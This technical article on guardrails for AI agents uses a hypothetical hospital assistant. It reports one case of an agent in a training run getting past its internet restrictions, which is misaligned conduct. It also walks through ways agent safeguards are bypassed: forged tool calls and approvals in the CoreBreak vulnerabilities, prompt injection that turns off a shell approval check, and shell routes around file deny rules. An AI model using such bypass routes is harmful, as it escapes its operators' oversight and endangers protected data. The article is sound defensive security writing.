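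Together, permission checks and a gateway covered all seven tool calls among the 15 actions. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane checked seven of those eight and killed one of them, but it missed one network message and all seven tool calls. The researchers didn't run all these controls together, but the combination would have covered 14 of the 15 actions if each had worked as it did separately.

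Toyoda and colleagues say the runs confirmed their predictions for the types of action they tested. This overstates the result for the kernel, since their matrix lists tool calls as something a guardrail there can check, and ActPlane checked none. They explain that the matrix shows what a guardrail could check from each position, while a product checks only the operations it has hooks for. Similarly, a policy engine inside the agent's process could check shell commands, but the Agents SDK's tool guardrails skip the built-in shell tool.

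They also conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information but not coverage. This holds for the five paths that bypass all of those designs, including direct file operations and background processes, but it seems too strong for the rest. A gateway alone can sometimes check a tool call hidden inside another tool, yet the matrix marks that path as bypassed when the same gateway is combined with permission checks. Adding a control shouldn't remove coverage, so that entry is probably a mistake.

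The totals can't tell a builder what share of real actions goes unchecked. That depends on traffic. If wₚ is the share of policy-relevant actions that take path p, and cₚ is the share of those that the control checks, then:

coverage = Σ wₚ × cₚ

guardscope helps to establish cₚ, but the builder has to measure wₚ in the actual application. An assistant that can act only through three function tools has no shell and may never use most of the 15 paths. A coding agent probably uses many of them every day.

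The tests have other limits, most of which Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge. The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the remaining entries rest on analysis. The study didn't measure how often the controls decide correctly or how well they resist an attack. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. The most relevant path for the hospital's three agents is delegation from one agent to another, which no run has tested. In every design between the bare system and the kernel, the outcome of delegation depends on whether the second agent inherits the first one's controls.

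## Tool calls that run without the model

Refusals, system prompts and content filters all depend on the model taking part in what the system does. In July and August 2026, Vercel, Google and Amazon disclosed four vulnerabilities in their agent software that let someone run a tool the model had not called. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented the vulnerabilities at the Black Hat security conference under the name CoreBreak.

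### Trusting the message history

An agent program calls the model in a loop and adds each reply and tool result to the message history. A tool call appears there as a block of data in a message labelled as the assistant's.

Sometimes the program has to resume a run that stopped before the tool ran, for example while the hospital's email waited for a doctor's approval. Asking the model again would take time and might produce a different email. A program can instead look at the last message, find the waiting call and run it. If H is the history and c is a tool call, this shortcut relies on the following:

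c is in the last message of H ⇒ the model wrote c.

That holds if only the program can write to H. But some chat applications keep the conversation in the user's browser and send all of it back with each new message, so the server doesn't have to store it. The user can then change the "assistant" label before the browser sends it. Approvals have the same weakness if the program treats any record marked "confirmed" as proof that a person confirmed the action.

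When a tool runs on a forged call, the model's refusals and system prompt have no effect, and filters on the model's input and output have nothing to inspect. Checks attached to the tool can still work, such as one that compares each email's recipient with a list of internal addresses.

### The four vulnerabilities

Each vulnerability has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and a severity score out of ten. In the table, Amazon's score and the release dates of Google's and Vercel's fixes come from *CoreBreak*, an independent analysis that trackr.live drafted with AI and had a person review. The other details come from the vendors' advisories.

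| Product | Access an attacker needed | Limit on the damage | Fix | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | A login that can call the harness | Only tools configured on that harness | On Amazon's servers, by 31 July | 8.6 |
| Google Agent Development Kit for Python (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to add or change events in the session history | None given | Version 2.5.0, 16 July | 9.3 |
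| Vercel's Codex harness (CVE-2026-64650) | Untrusted code in the sandbox, on Linux, during an active session | Only host tools available to that session | Version 1.0.29, 10 July | 6.3 |
| Vercel's OpenCode harness (CVE-2026-64651) | Same as for Codex | Same as for Codex | Version 1.0.28, 10 July | 6.3 |

AgentCore is Amazon's service for hosting agents, and its harness is a ready-made agent loop that customers configure. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the loop could run the named tool without calling the model, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). AWS now rejects such requests before they reach the loop, and customers don't have to install anything.

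The possible damage depends on the customer's tool list, and the hospital's list includes email. Someone can also use the harness without having their own login to it. If the hospital's web application logs in to the harness and forwards whatever messages a clerk's browser sends, the clerk can use the application's access. AWS's *Security and access controls* tells customers to validate messages from users they don't fully trust before forwarding them. The harness also passes on other fields without checking them. Some can redirect a model request, including its credentials, to another server, and one can load outside instructions and scripts. An application shouldn't let a browser set any of these fields.

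Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets a builder mark a tool as needing confirmation, which pauses the call until a person or another system replies. According to ADK's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, the identifier in the reply should match the one in the request. This match links the reply to a request but doesn't establish which action will follow. According to Google's description of a flaw in ADK, published in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the arguments matched the original call.

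A doctor in the hospital might approve an email to another ward. Someone who could alter the session history could then forge a confirmation to send a different email to an outside address. A second flaw in ADK's resumable mode made it accept tool calls inside events written by the user. trackr.live reports that version 2.5.0 fixed both flaws.

Google's score of 9.3 is based on an attacker needing no privileges or special conditions. But the attacker must be able to write to the session history, and whether this requires a login depends on the application. The score may be right for a public chatbot that accepts events from anyone, but it seems too high for an application that keeps its sessions in a private database. NVD hasn't published its own score.

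The affected versions are also uncertain. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists versions back to 0.1.0, but tool confirmation only arrived in Python with version 1.14.0, so the list is probably too broad. The advice to upgrade is the same either way.

Two Vercel packages connect the company's AI software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent works in an isolated sandbox, while tools that hold secrets or deploy software stay on the host machine. A relay passes tool calls from the sandbox to the host. According to Vercel's advisories, filed through GitHub and included in NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script.

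A command line doesn't prove which program is running, because whoever starts the process chooses the command line's text. Malicious code in a software package could therefore use the host's tools to look up secrets or call cloud services without a request from the model. The patched relay accepts a request only if it has a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool and input of an observed model call. Builders who couldn't upgrade could keep untrusted code out of the sandbox or give the session only harmless tools.

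Mistakes in the records could mislead a builder checking for affected software. The description of CVE-2026-64650 names the OpenCode package, but the flaw it describes is in the Codex package, which is correctly named in the record's title, Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026). The description of the OpenCode flaw gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* lists every version below 1.0.29 as affected. Using version 1.0.29 or later of both packages avoids the problem.

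There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaws in a real attack, according to trackr.live. This is weak reassurance, because a forged tool call would look normal in a log that doesn't record who wrote each call.

### Self-hosted agents

The Python version of Strands, Amazon's open-source agent SDK, will run a tool call in the last message of the history without calling the model, as Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns. Strands Agents' *strands.event_loop.event_loop*, however, describes the loop as executing tools "based on model requests". The guide treats this as a matter of trust in the input, so builders who run Strands on their own have to add their own validation and stop outsiders from writing to the history. In August 2026, trackr.live reported that this behaviour had no CVE of its own and no patched release.

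Leaving it this way is defensible, because programs need to resume paused runs and a library can't determine where its caller got a message. But a warning in the documentation helps only the builders who read it. Strands could instead require builders to mark a history as trusted before it runs a call from that history.

AgentCore Runtime, which hosts agent code that customers supply, also lacks the harness's protection. AWS tells those customers to check that the user's prompt is plain text and to reject or remove any tool calls before the input reaches the agent.

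The simplest option is for the hospital to accept only text from the browser and keep the history on its own server. The code has to enforce this, because a field meant for text may also accept a list of structured messages. If the application must accept a history from outside, rejecting any request that contains a tool call is safer than removing the call. According to Strands Agents, removing a message can leave an earlier one with a tool call as the last message, so the removal has to repeat until the last message contains none.

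Removing tool calls from the history also leaves any forged tool results in place. The model might read a forged result recording a patient's consent to a disclosure, and then write a genuine call to send the email.

### The difference from prompt injection

Prompt injection has to work through the model, so its success depends on the wording and the model's training, whereas a forged call bypasses the model and depends on neither. A more careful model wouldn't have fixed any of the four vulnerabilities, and testing the model's refusals wouldn't have found them.

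However, prompt injection usually requires less access than forging a call, which takes a login, a way into the session history or code running in the sandbox. Anyone who can send the hospital a letter can try injection, so it is probably the more common danger for an assistant that reads outside documents. The forged-call problem is easier to fix because ordinary software can track where a call came from. The NCSC's David C argued that no comparable fix separates instructions from data inside a model.

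An attack can also combine the two. Injected text might cause a coding agent to install a malicious package, and the package's code would then have the access needed to exploit Vercel's vulnerabilities. The CoreBreak research included a case in which injected instructions made Amazon's browser and code tools reveal the agent's cloud credentials, according to *CoreBreak proves agent guardrails must live outside the agent* (2026) by Redpanda, which sells software for controlling agents. That attack used the model, so the name CoreBreak covers more than forged calls.

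### Recording who made the call

The first repair is to record the source of each message. The receiving program should determine the source from the connection the message arrived on and ignore any label inside the message. A tool call then counts as the model's only if the program received it directly from the model.

Amazon now does something similar for functions that run in the customer's own application. The harness stores the model's call, and the application can resume the function only by returning a matching result in the same session. In August, according to trackr.live, the documented method had the application send back both the call and the result, so the application itself supplied the evidence that the model had made the call.

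If the history has to pass through the browser, the server can sign each message and reject altered ones. The signature should also cover the session and the message's position, so that no one can copy a genuine call from one conversation into another.

### Binding an approval to one call

An approval should also apply to a single, exact call. Let p be the call that the program stored when it asked for approval, a the reply, and c the call that it is about to run. The program should run c only if:

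- a answers the request for p, has not expired and has not been used before;
- c has the same tool and arguments as p;
- the tool belongs to the agent that is running.

The easiest way to meet the second condition is to ignore any tool name or arguments in the reply and run the stored call. Redpanda says its product works this way. The product also records who approved the call and which version of the policy applied.

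Some approvals are meant to change the action. In one of Google's examples, an employee asks for time off and the manager replies with the number of days to allow. The tool uses the smaller of the requested and allowed numbers, so the manager can shorten the leave but can't extend it. An email has no comparable limit, so if the doctor rewrites the summary, the program should treat the result as a new call and check it again for identifiers.

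The doctor also needs to see the stored recipient and text, because a description written by the model could be wrong. And binding doesn't help if the model can change the setting that requires approval.

Approval records from before the ADK fix don't prove that the tool and arguments that ran were the ones a person approved. A hospital that used ADK for its emails could compare those records with the mail server's log.

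### Authorising again at dispatch

Even a genuine call can break the policy, because prompt injection can make the model write a call that does. Permissions may also change while a call waits for approval, for instance if a patient withdraws consent. The system should therefore check permission again at dispatch, just before the tool runs. Like OWASP, AWS leaves authorisation to the downstream services, according to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*, and describes the agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper".

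Those services have to identify the user behind each request. On AgentCore, the harness can pass the user's identity to the tools when callers sign in with OAuth, but it doesn't when they use AWS's own request signing. A hospital that chose request signing would need another way for the records tool to distinguish a ward clerk from a consultant.

A builder can also put a gateway in front of AgentCore Runtime to apply policies and guardrails. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that anyone who can reach the runtime directly bypasses all of them, so the runtime must accept requests only from the gateway.

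Redpanda tested checks outside the agent in 3,621 trials with four models. Agents leaked protected data or completed forbidden actions in 57.6 per cent of trials when their only safeguard was instructions in the prompt, compared with 0.2 per cent when Redpanda's software checked each tool call. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second model that reviewed the output still failed in 58.6 per cent of trials, because it read the text only after the tools had run.

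The company was testing its own product, so independent results would be more convincing. The trials support checking permission at dispatch, but they used prompt injection rather than forged calls, so they don't show how well the product handles a CoreBreak attack.

The program should log which model response produced each tool call so that the calls can be audited later. If that link is missing, trackr.live suggests searching for tools that ran with no earlier model call in the same turn. It acknowledges that its sample search is much cruder, because it looks only at the first tool call and the first model call in each trace. A model call at the start would hide any forged tool calls that followed. A search that uses the wrong event names may also find nothing, even if forged calls occurred.

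### One flaw or several

Redpanda calls CoreBreak "one structural flaw" and claims that all three vendors put enforcement where the agent could reach it. This doesn't fit the Amazon case, where the problem was a message from the caller. Redpanda also describes two ways to bypass the model: planting a tool call in the history and forging an approval. Neither matches Vercel's relay, which trusted a process because of its command line.

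Amazon's flaw is officially classified as a failure to validate the type of an input, while Google's and Vercel's are classified as incorrect authorisation. The flaws needed separate patches, so a team that had fixed one would still have been exposed to the others.

On the other hand, these bugs have more in common than the label "ordinary input-validation bugs" suggests. Removing tool calls from incoming requests would have stopped the Amazon attack, but not a change made directly to Google's session history or a request from inside Vercel's sandbox. All four could have been prevented if each program had checked, before running a tool, that the exact call was in a record of what the model asked for. Instead, the programs relied on a message's format, a confirmation or a command line.

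Web developers have long known not to trust a price or an account number just because it comes back from a page their own server produced. The same mistake is easier to make in agent software because the message history holds both the conversation and the instructions for running tools. The record of the model's calls therefore needs separate protection. If the record is in the same database as the history, with the same write permissions, an attacker who can forge a call could also forge the record that appears to authorise it.

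## Reaching the same effect through another tool

Suppose the hospital decides that its appointments desk shouldn't read patients' records through the assistant, so the builder removes the record tool from the desk's version. The builder keeps the database tool because the desk needs it to look up clinic times. This leaves the records unprotected, because they are in the same database and a query on the right table returns everything the record tool would have returned.

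The hospital's rule is really about an effect. Let E(c, s) be the part of call c's effect that the policy covers when the system is in state s. Two calls are equivalent if they have the same E, and a guardrail g treats tools consistently only if:

E(c₁, s) = E(c₂, s) ⇒ g(c₁, s) = g(c₂, s).

A rule based on tool names can break this condition whenever two tools reach the same data. The state matters because the same call can have different effects at different times. For example, a harmless query on the appointments table can expose diagnoses once someone adds a column for them.

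The condition is easier to meet with narrow tools. A tool that sends one of three standard letters to one of twelve partner clinics has 36 possible combinations, and a person could review them all. A shell, by contrast, runs almost any command the operating system accepts, so it can read and change files, connect to the internet and start other programs. The tool's name indicates almost nothing about what a particular call will do, so a rule has to examine the command itself, which can be a small program.

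### File rules and shell commands

Coding agents usually have both a tool for reading files and a shell that can read the same files, so their makers document this problem in detail. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can write a rule that denies access to a file of passwords. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, the rule applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as opening a named file. It doesn't apply to a command that searches the whole folder without naming the file, or to a script that opens the file.

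Anthropic has closed some of these gaps. In version 2.1.257, Claude Code began checking files redirected into a command as input, and in version 2.1.290 it began checking pasted image paths. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for a linked folder could fail to apply to the same folder at its real location.

Rules about the commands themselves have a similar weakness. Claude Code first does some canonicalisation by splitting compound commands into parts and stripping certain wrappers (programs that run another program). Even so, Anthropic warns that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub can fail to match the same request with an extra option or a different protocol. Some allow rules are also broader than they look. If a developer approves every command that starts with a wrapper that Claude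 Code doesn't strip, the approval can cover any program the wrapper runs.

Claude Code treats at least one pair of tools as equivalent when it enforces bans. In Cowork, part of Anthropic's desktop app, shell commands go through a tool with a different name. Claude Code extends a ban on the ordinary shell to that tool, but doesn't extend permissions to it. Symbolic links are handled similarly, in that a deny rule applies if either the requested path or the real location matches, while an allow rule applies only if both match. This is a sensible default when software can't verify that two routes are equivalent, but someone still has to identify each pair of tools.

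OpenAI's Codex combines file and network rules in a permission profile, which applies to sandboxed commands on the user's machine. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists what the profile leaves to other controls, including app connectors, MCP servers, browser use and actions a user has approved to run outside the sandbox. A developer who blocks a folder in the profile still has to check whether an MCP server can read it.

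In Cursor, another coding tool, developers list off-limits files in .cursorignore. According to a reply from Cursor in the forum thread *Documentation feedback*, the built-in tools always check this list, but shell commands follow it only if they run inside the sandbox. The sandbox applies the list only in projects under Git version control, according to another reply in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*. A developer who unpacks a copy of a project without its Git data could lose the protection for shell commands without changing a rule. Builders have to test each route to a file separately unless they generate all these settings from one policy.

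### What an operating-system sandbox adds

A sandbox applies its rules to the running process instead of the text of a command. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the rules allow it, and any program it starts inherits the same rules. Two commands that open the same file are therefore both allowed or both blocked, even if they are written differently. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that the rules still apply if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

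Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so the built-in reading tool can still open a file that is blocked only in the sandbox settings. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one of these routes doesn't automatically cover the other. Permission rules have less of this problem because Claude Code adds their paths to the sandbox's configuration, so with the sandbox on, a single rule against reading a file should cover both routes. An administrator also needs to stop users from adding exceptions, since the sandbox's settings for allowed reading override those for denied reading.

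A sandbox's default settings also need checking. By default, Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write only in the working folder but read nearly the whole computer, including folders that commonly hold login credentials. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless someone changes the setting. On macOS, Codex instead refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy.

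Some ordinary software doesn't work inside a sandbox. Docker, which developers use to run programs in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and Google Cloud's command-line tool may fail there on macOS. Anthropic suggests listing such programs as exceptions that run outside the sandbox, without its protection. Anthropic says the sandbox has a minimal effect on speed but doesn't report how many tasks fail inside it.

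Users may also work around a sandbox that gets in their way. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a user reports that a sandbox blocked the project's own copy of Python because it treated files on Git's ignore list as off limits. One of the user's workarounds was to disable entries in that list between commits, which also removed the protection from any secrets listed there. This is a single complaint, but it is a reason to test a sandbox on everyday work before making it compulsory.

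### Settings that the model could change

A human approval step can stop a harmful shell command if the model can't turn the step off. Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for Amazon's agent SDK, includes a shell tool that asks the operator to approve each command. The model could also set the tool's non_interactive parameter. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), text injected into content the agent read could lead the model to set this parameter to true, and the command then ran without approval. Unlike the forged approvals in CoreBreak, this required no false record, because an argument in a genuine tool call disabled the check.

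AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 and published the advisory on 3 August 2026. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed a similar flaw in the package's tool for running Python code. A second tool, which bundles several calls into one, could pass along the setting that skipped approval. The bypass worked only if an agent had both tools, so a reviewer who tested either one alone could have missed it.

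In the repaired version, the Python tool takes this setting only from an environment variable, which the operator controls. Other tools could use the same approach. The model would choose the arguments that describe the task, and the operator's configuration or the user's login would determine whether a check runs and whose data the call may access. However, an operator who wants one harmless script to run unattended can no longer let the model skip approval for that script alone.

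### Blocklists and allowlists

Amazon's AgentCore SDK has a function that installs packages for an agent's code by inserting their names into an installation command. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (June 2026), the function screened those names with an incomplete blocklist, so the installer could interpret a crafted name as an option. The installer could then download packages from an outsider's server or expose files in the sandbox.

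Version 1.6.1 fixed that flaw. Five weeks after the first advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) reported that another flaw in the same function might let a logged-in user run commands in the sandbox. It affected every version before 1.18.1, including 1.6.1. AWS classified both flaws the same way, but the second advisory doesn't mention a blocklist. Together, the flaws are therefore good evidence that a fix for one kind of bad input can miss others, but only the first is direct evidence against blocklists.

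The weakness of a blocklist is easy to state formally. Let F be the set of inputs that would break the policy:

- A blocklist B lets x through if x ∉ B, so it is safe only if F ⊆ B.
- An allowlist A lets x through only if x ∈ A, so it is safe if A ∩ F = ∅.

A safe blocklist requires the builder to know every member of F, which may grow when the installer gains a new option, while a safe allowlist only requires examining the entries on it. AWS's workaround for the first flaw is a fixed list of approved package names. For the second flaw, AWS tells applications that must accept new names to validate them against strict naming rules.

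An allowlist can still fail if it checks the wrong part of an action. The Strands package's web request tool lets an operator restrict a credential to approved hostnames, but the model could also choose a proxy, a server that relays the request. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) explains that the approved hostname passed the check, but the request and its credential went to the proxy first. A list can also be too broad. Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can let data leak out, because the sandbox's network filter checks the hostname without decrypting the traffic.

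An allowlist of email recipients would stop the hospital's assistant from sending an identifiable record to a stranger, but it would also block a legitimate referral to a specialist who isn't on the list yet. If nobody can add the specialist over the weekend, staff may send the referral from a personal account, where none of the assistant's guardrails apply.

### Sequences of permitted calls

Tool calls that are harmless separately can together disclose private information. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's record and saves a summary in a shared folder. Both actions keep the identifiers inside the hospital, so the policy allows them. The assistant then emails the saved file to an outside clinic, and the guardrail approves the email because the recipient is on the approved list and the covering message contains no names. A check that opened the attachment could catch this particular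 leak.

In other cases, no single call contains anything for the check to find. Say the hospital lets the assistant tell an outside researcher how many patients on a ward have a certain infection. The answer is 12 on Monday and 11 on Tuesday. If the researcher knows that one patient went home and nothing else changed, they can infer that this patient had the infection. Tuesday's answer would have been harmless on its own. A guardrail that checks one call at a time doesn't take Monday's answer into account, so it must either block Tuesday's answer even when it is harmless or allow it even when it discloses the diagnosis.

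The guardrail needs to remember what has happened. If hᵢ₋₁ is the stored history before call cᵢ, and rᵢ is the call's result, then:

decisionᵢ = g(cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)
hᵢ = u(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, rᵢ)

Here, u is the rule for updating the history. How much to store depends on the policy. To catch the emailed summary, the hospital could store only whether the session has read a patient record, and require approval for any later email to an outside address. That would miss a summary that someone emails from a new session the next day, unless the file itself carried a label. To catch the two counts, the guardrail would need a record of every answer the researcher had received, no matter which staff member had asked for it. Even that record would omit what the researcher had learned elsewhere.

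Coding agents face the same problem with files and network access, and Anthropic warns that a sandbox needs limits on both. A compromised agent could read credentials and send them out if its network access isn't limited, or alter system files to gain network access if its file access isn't. A developer who adds an exception to one set of limits should therefore check that it doesn't undo the other.

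The harmful effect may also come after the agent has finished. OpenAI points out that files an agent writes inside a sandbox can later run outside it, for example when someone uses a build script that the agent changed. A check on the original action would detect only an ordinary edit in a folder where the agent may write. OpenAI therefore advises treating changes to scripts and startup files as sensitive. This requires more reviewing, because coding agents routinely edit build scripts.

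### Limiting what any tool can reach

For the appointments desk, the most direct fix is to give the assistant a database account that can't read the records table. The database will then reject every query for a record, whether it comes from the record tool, the database tool or a script. For staff who are allowed to read some records, the assistant should use each person's access rights, not a shared account like the one in OWASP's example.

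The user's identity has to come from the login, because the model could change an identity passed as an argument. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) describes memory tools that separated customers' data only by namespace, a label the model could set. A logged-in user could get the model to supply another customer's label and then read, change or delete that customer's stored memories.

Limiting credentials has drawbacks. An overnight report runs with no user logged in, so it needs its own account. A summary that covers several wards may fail if the person asking has access to only one. Credentials also don't stop a ward clerk who is allowed to read a record from sending it to the wrong place.

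Narrow tools reduce what a permitted user can do by mistake. The builder could replace the desk's free-form database queries with a few fixed ones, such as this week's clinic times. But staff would then have to wait for a developer whenever the fixed queries didn't answer their question. The loss would be much greater for a coding agent, which needs a shell to run tests and build software, so a sandbox is usually more practical there.

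Network limits reduce the damage when other checks fail. Codex turns off network access for commands by default, and OpenAI requires approval for unfamiliar domains when it uses Codex internally. These limits can fail too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Tight limits also interrupt ordinary work, since downloading a package or opening an online manual may need approval. The hospital can't rely on network limits alone, because the assistant must reach the mail server, which can deliver a message to almost anyone.

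Another option is to remove secrets before the agent handles untrusted content. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes stored secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent can't leak those secrets, but it also can't test code against a service that needs one of them. The hospital can't use this approach for patient data, because the assistant has to read a record to summarise it.

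The hospital could instead track sensitive data with labels that carry over to copies and summaries, like those for untrusted text. The email check could then stop a message that drew on a record, even if the text contained no patient number. But the clerk's anonymous summary also draws on a record, so the assistant will block that legitimate email along with the leak unless a person or a reliable de-identification step removes the label.

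## Enforcing one policy at every layer

A hospital that has added all these checks will have its rule about identifiers in many places, including a line in the system prompt, a pattern in the email filter, a restricted database account and a list of approved recipients. Someone has to keep them consistent. If the hospital introduces a new kind of patient number and updates only the email filter, a web search can still send that number out. The alternative is to keep one versioned policy and have every layer get its decisions from the same component.

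*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes how this works for tool calls. An enforcement point intercepts each call before it runs and sends the tool's name, arguments and context to a decision point. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns one of four decisions: allow, deny, require approval, or transform (for instance, by masking a secret). The enforcement point applies the decision and logs what happened. The decision point can't block a call itself, so the policy has no effect on a route that lacks an enforcement point.

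The hospital needs enforcement points at five places:

- At input, software attaches the clerk's identity to the request and rejects forged history.
- At retrieval, it limits the query to records this clerk may read. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise filtering here, before the results reach the model.
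- At tool dispatch, it can stop the email.
- At the tool result, it labels a record as patient data and a letter from outside as untrusted.
- At output, it checks the reply against what the reader may know.

All five should use the same version of the policy, and each log entry should name that version. A policy change also affects requests waiting for approval. If a doctor approves an email under version 6 and the hospital has since moved to version 7, the email needs a new decision. Redpanda's developers acknowledge that their released prototype doesn't cancel a pending request when the policy changes.

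### The facts behind a decision

A decision based on unreliable facts is itself unreliable, so the model shouldn't supply any fact that can cause an action to be allowed.

| Fact | Where software should get it | What it shouldn't rely on |
|---|---|---|
| User | The login | A name in the chat or in a tool argument |
| Agent | The platform that runs the agent | The agent's description of its own role |
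| Tool | A register of tools and their possible effects | The tool's name alone |
| Arguments | The exact call about to run, after canonicalisation | The model's summary of the call |
| Data origin | Labels added when the data arrived | The wording of the data |
| Approval | A stored record that matches this call | A message stating that someone approved |

Some of these facts are hard to get. A rule about patient numbers is easier to apply if the records tool declares which field holds the number, but most tools don't declare the structure of their results. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Redpanda's trials, cites a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 declared this structure. For the rest, someone has to write the description and update it whenever the tool changes.

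### From a sentence to a decision

"Patient identifiers may not leave the hospital" is clear to a person but incomplete as an instruction to software. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, suggests rewriting such a rule as a set of seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the hospital, the parts could be:

- a, the actor: the assistant, working for a logged-in member of staff
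- x, the action: anything that sends content out of the hospital
- r, the protected resource: patient identifiers
- φ, the condition: the content contains an identifier
- δ, the decision: deny
- ε, the evidence: a log entry with the call, the facts and the policy version
- o, the owner: the hospital's data protection officer

Filling in the parts forces the hospital to settle what the sentence left open. Suppose it decides that names, patient numbers, addresses and dates of birth are identifiers. Software may still miss a patient whom a combination of details gives away, so the hospital also requires a doctor to approve any outside message that draws on a record. In pseudocode:

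```
policy "patient identifiers", version 7

decide(user, agent, tool, arguments, origin, approval):
    if any fact except approval is missing       -> deny
    if this user or agent may not make the call  -> deny
    if the effects of the call are unknown       -> deny
    if nothing leaves the hospital               -> allow
    if the content contains an identifier        -> deny
    if origin includes a patient record
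       and no approval matches this exact call   -> ask
    otherwise                                    -> allow
```

The line banning identifiers comes before the line about approval, so a doctor who approves a message without reading it closely can't release a patient number that the software has found.

The ward clerk makes two requests. The first, as before, is to email a summary of blood results to an outside specialist without the patient's name or number. In the second, the clerk wants the patient's number included and says the patient has agreed.

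| Enforcement point | Anonymous summary | Summary with the patient's number |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Allow, and attach the clerk's identity | Allow, but don't store the claim of consent as a fact |
| Retrieval | Allow, because the clerk may read this record | Allow, for the same reason |
| Tool result | Allow, and label the text as patient data | Allow, and label the text as patient data |
| Tool dispatch | Ask; a doctor approves the exact message, then allow | Deny, because the body contains a patient number |
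| Output | Allow; the clerk learns that the email has gone | Allow; the clerk learns why it hasn't |

If the model puts the number into a web search after the denial, the decision point denies that call too, because the rule covers anything that leaves the hospital. This works only if the register lists web search as a tool that sends data out.

One drawback of this policy is that a doctor has to read every outside message that draws on a record. The policy also blocks normal referrals, because a specialist needs the name of the patient they are going to treat. A real hospital would have to write an exception for referrals, and the system would need additional facts to apply it, such as whether a referral is on file.

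### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

A builder doesn't have to write the decision point from scratch. Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules, which AWS developed. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), which uses LLMs to write such rules, each one permits or forbids something for a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and can add conditions. A schema lists the types and attributes that rules may mention, so a validator can catch a misspelled attribute before anyone uses the rule. Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit applies, and an applicable forbid overrides any permit. The hospital's ban could look like this:

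```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.leaves_hospital && context.contains_identifier };
```

Other software has to work out whether the message leaves the hospital and whether it contains an identifier, and Cedar only combines the answers. Cedar also has no "ask" outcome, so Millstone and colleagues add notes to their Cedar rules that mark when the surrounding software should hold a call for a person to review or remove a field.

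Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose open-source policy engine. An application sends it structured data, gets a decision back, and must enforce that decision itself. Companies use it for cloud infrastructure and software releases, so a hospital's IT department might be able to add the assistant's rules to a system it already runs.

AWS sells a ready-made version of the tool-dispatch check for agents. According to AWS, once a builder attaches a Cedar policy to an AgentCore Gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policy doesn't permit.

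### Rules written by hand or compiled from a document

Engineers can write the rules by hand, which works well for a few tools. Sigdel and Baral tested five sets of hand-written rules in 225 simulated runs, which replayed sequences of tool calls after some of the calls had been made unsafe. Lists of allowed and denied tools stopped none of the unsafe calls. Adding limits on arguments and on the number of calls stopped 59.7 per cent, and adding approvals and redaction raised this to 68.1 per cent. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.6 to 6.7 per cent. The runs used no LLM, and a replayed script can't switch to a permitted way of finishing the task, so the loss would probably be smaller with a real agent.

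For a long policy document, writing every rule by hand takes a lot of work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns such a document into rules in four passes:

1. Software splits the document into clauses.
2. An LLM proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and only rules that a majority of the attempts agree on survive.
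3. Software checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third pass found structural faults in 37 per cent of the proposed airline rules and 13 per cent of the proposed retail rules for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The sentence "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools that perform the login. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight. The pass caught these faults through simple comparisons with the tool list, without a theorem prover or a second LLM.

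With the compiled rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. Subtracting violations from the totals shows that acceptable calls fell only from 119 to 113 for the airline and rose from 423 to 542 for the shop, so the gate didn't reduce violations simply by stopping the agent from working. However, Yu and colleagues wrote the reference rules for counting violations themselves, so an independent encoding could give different rates.

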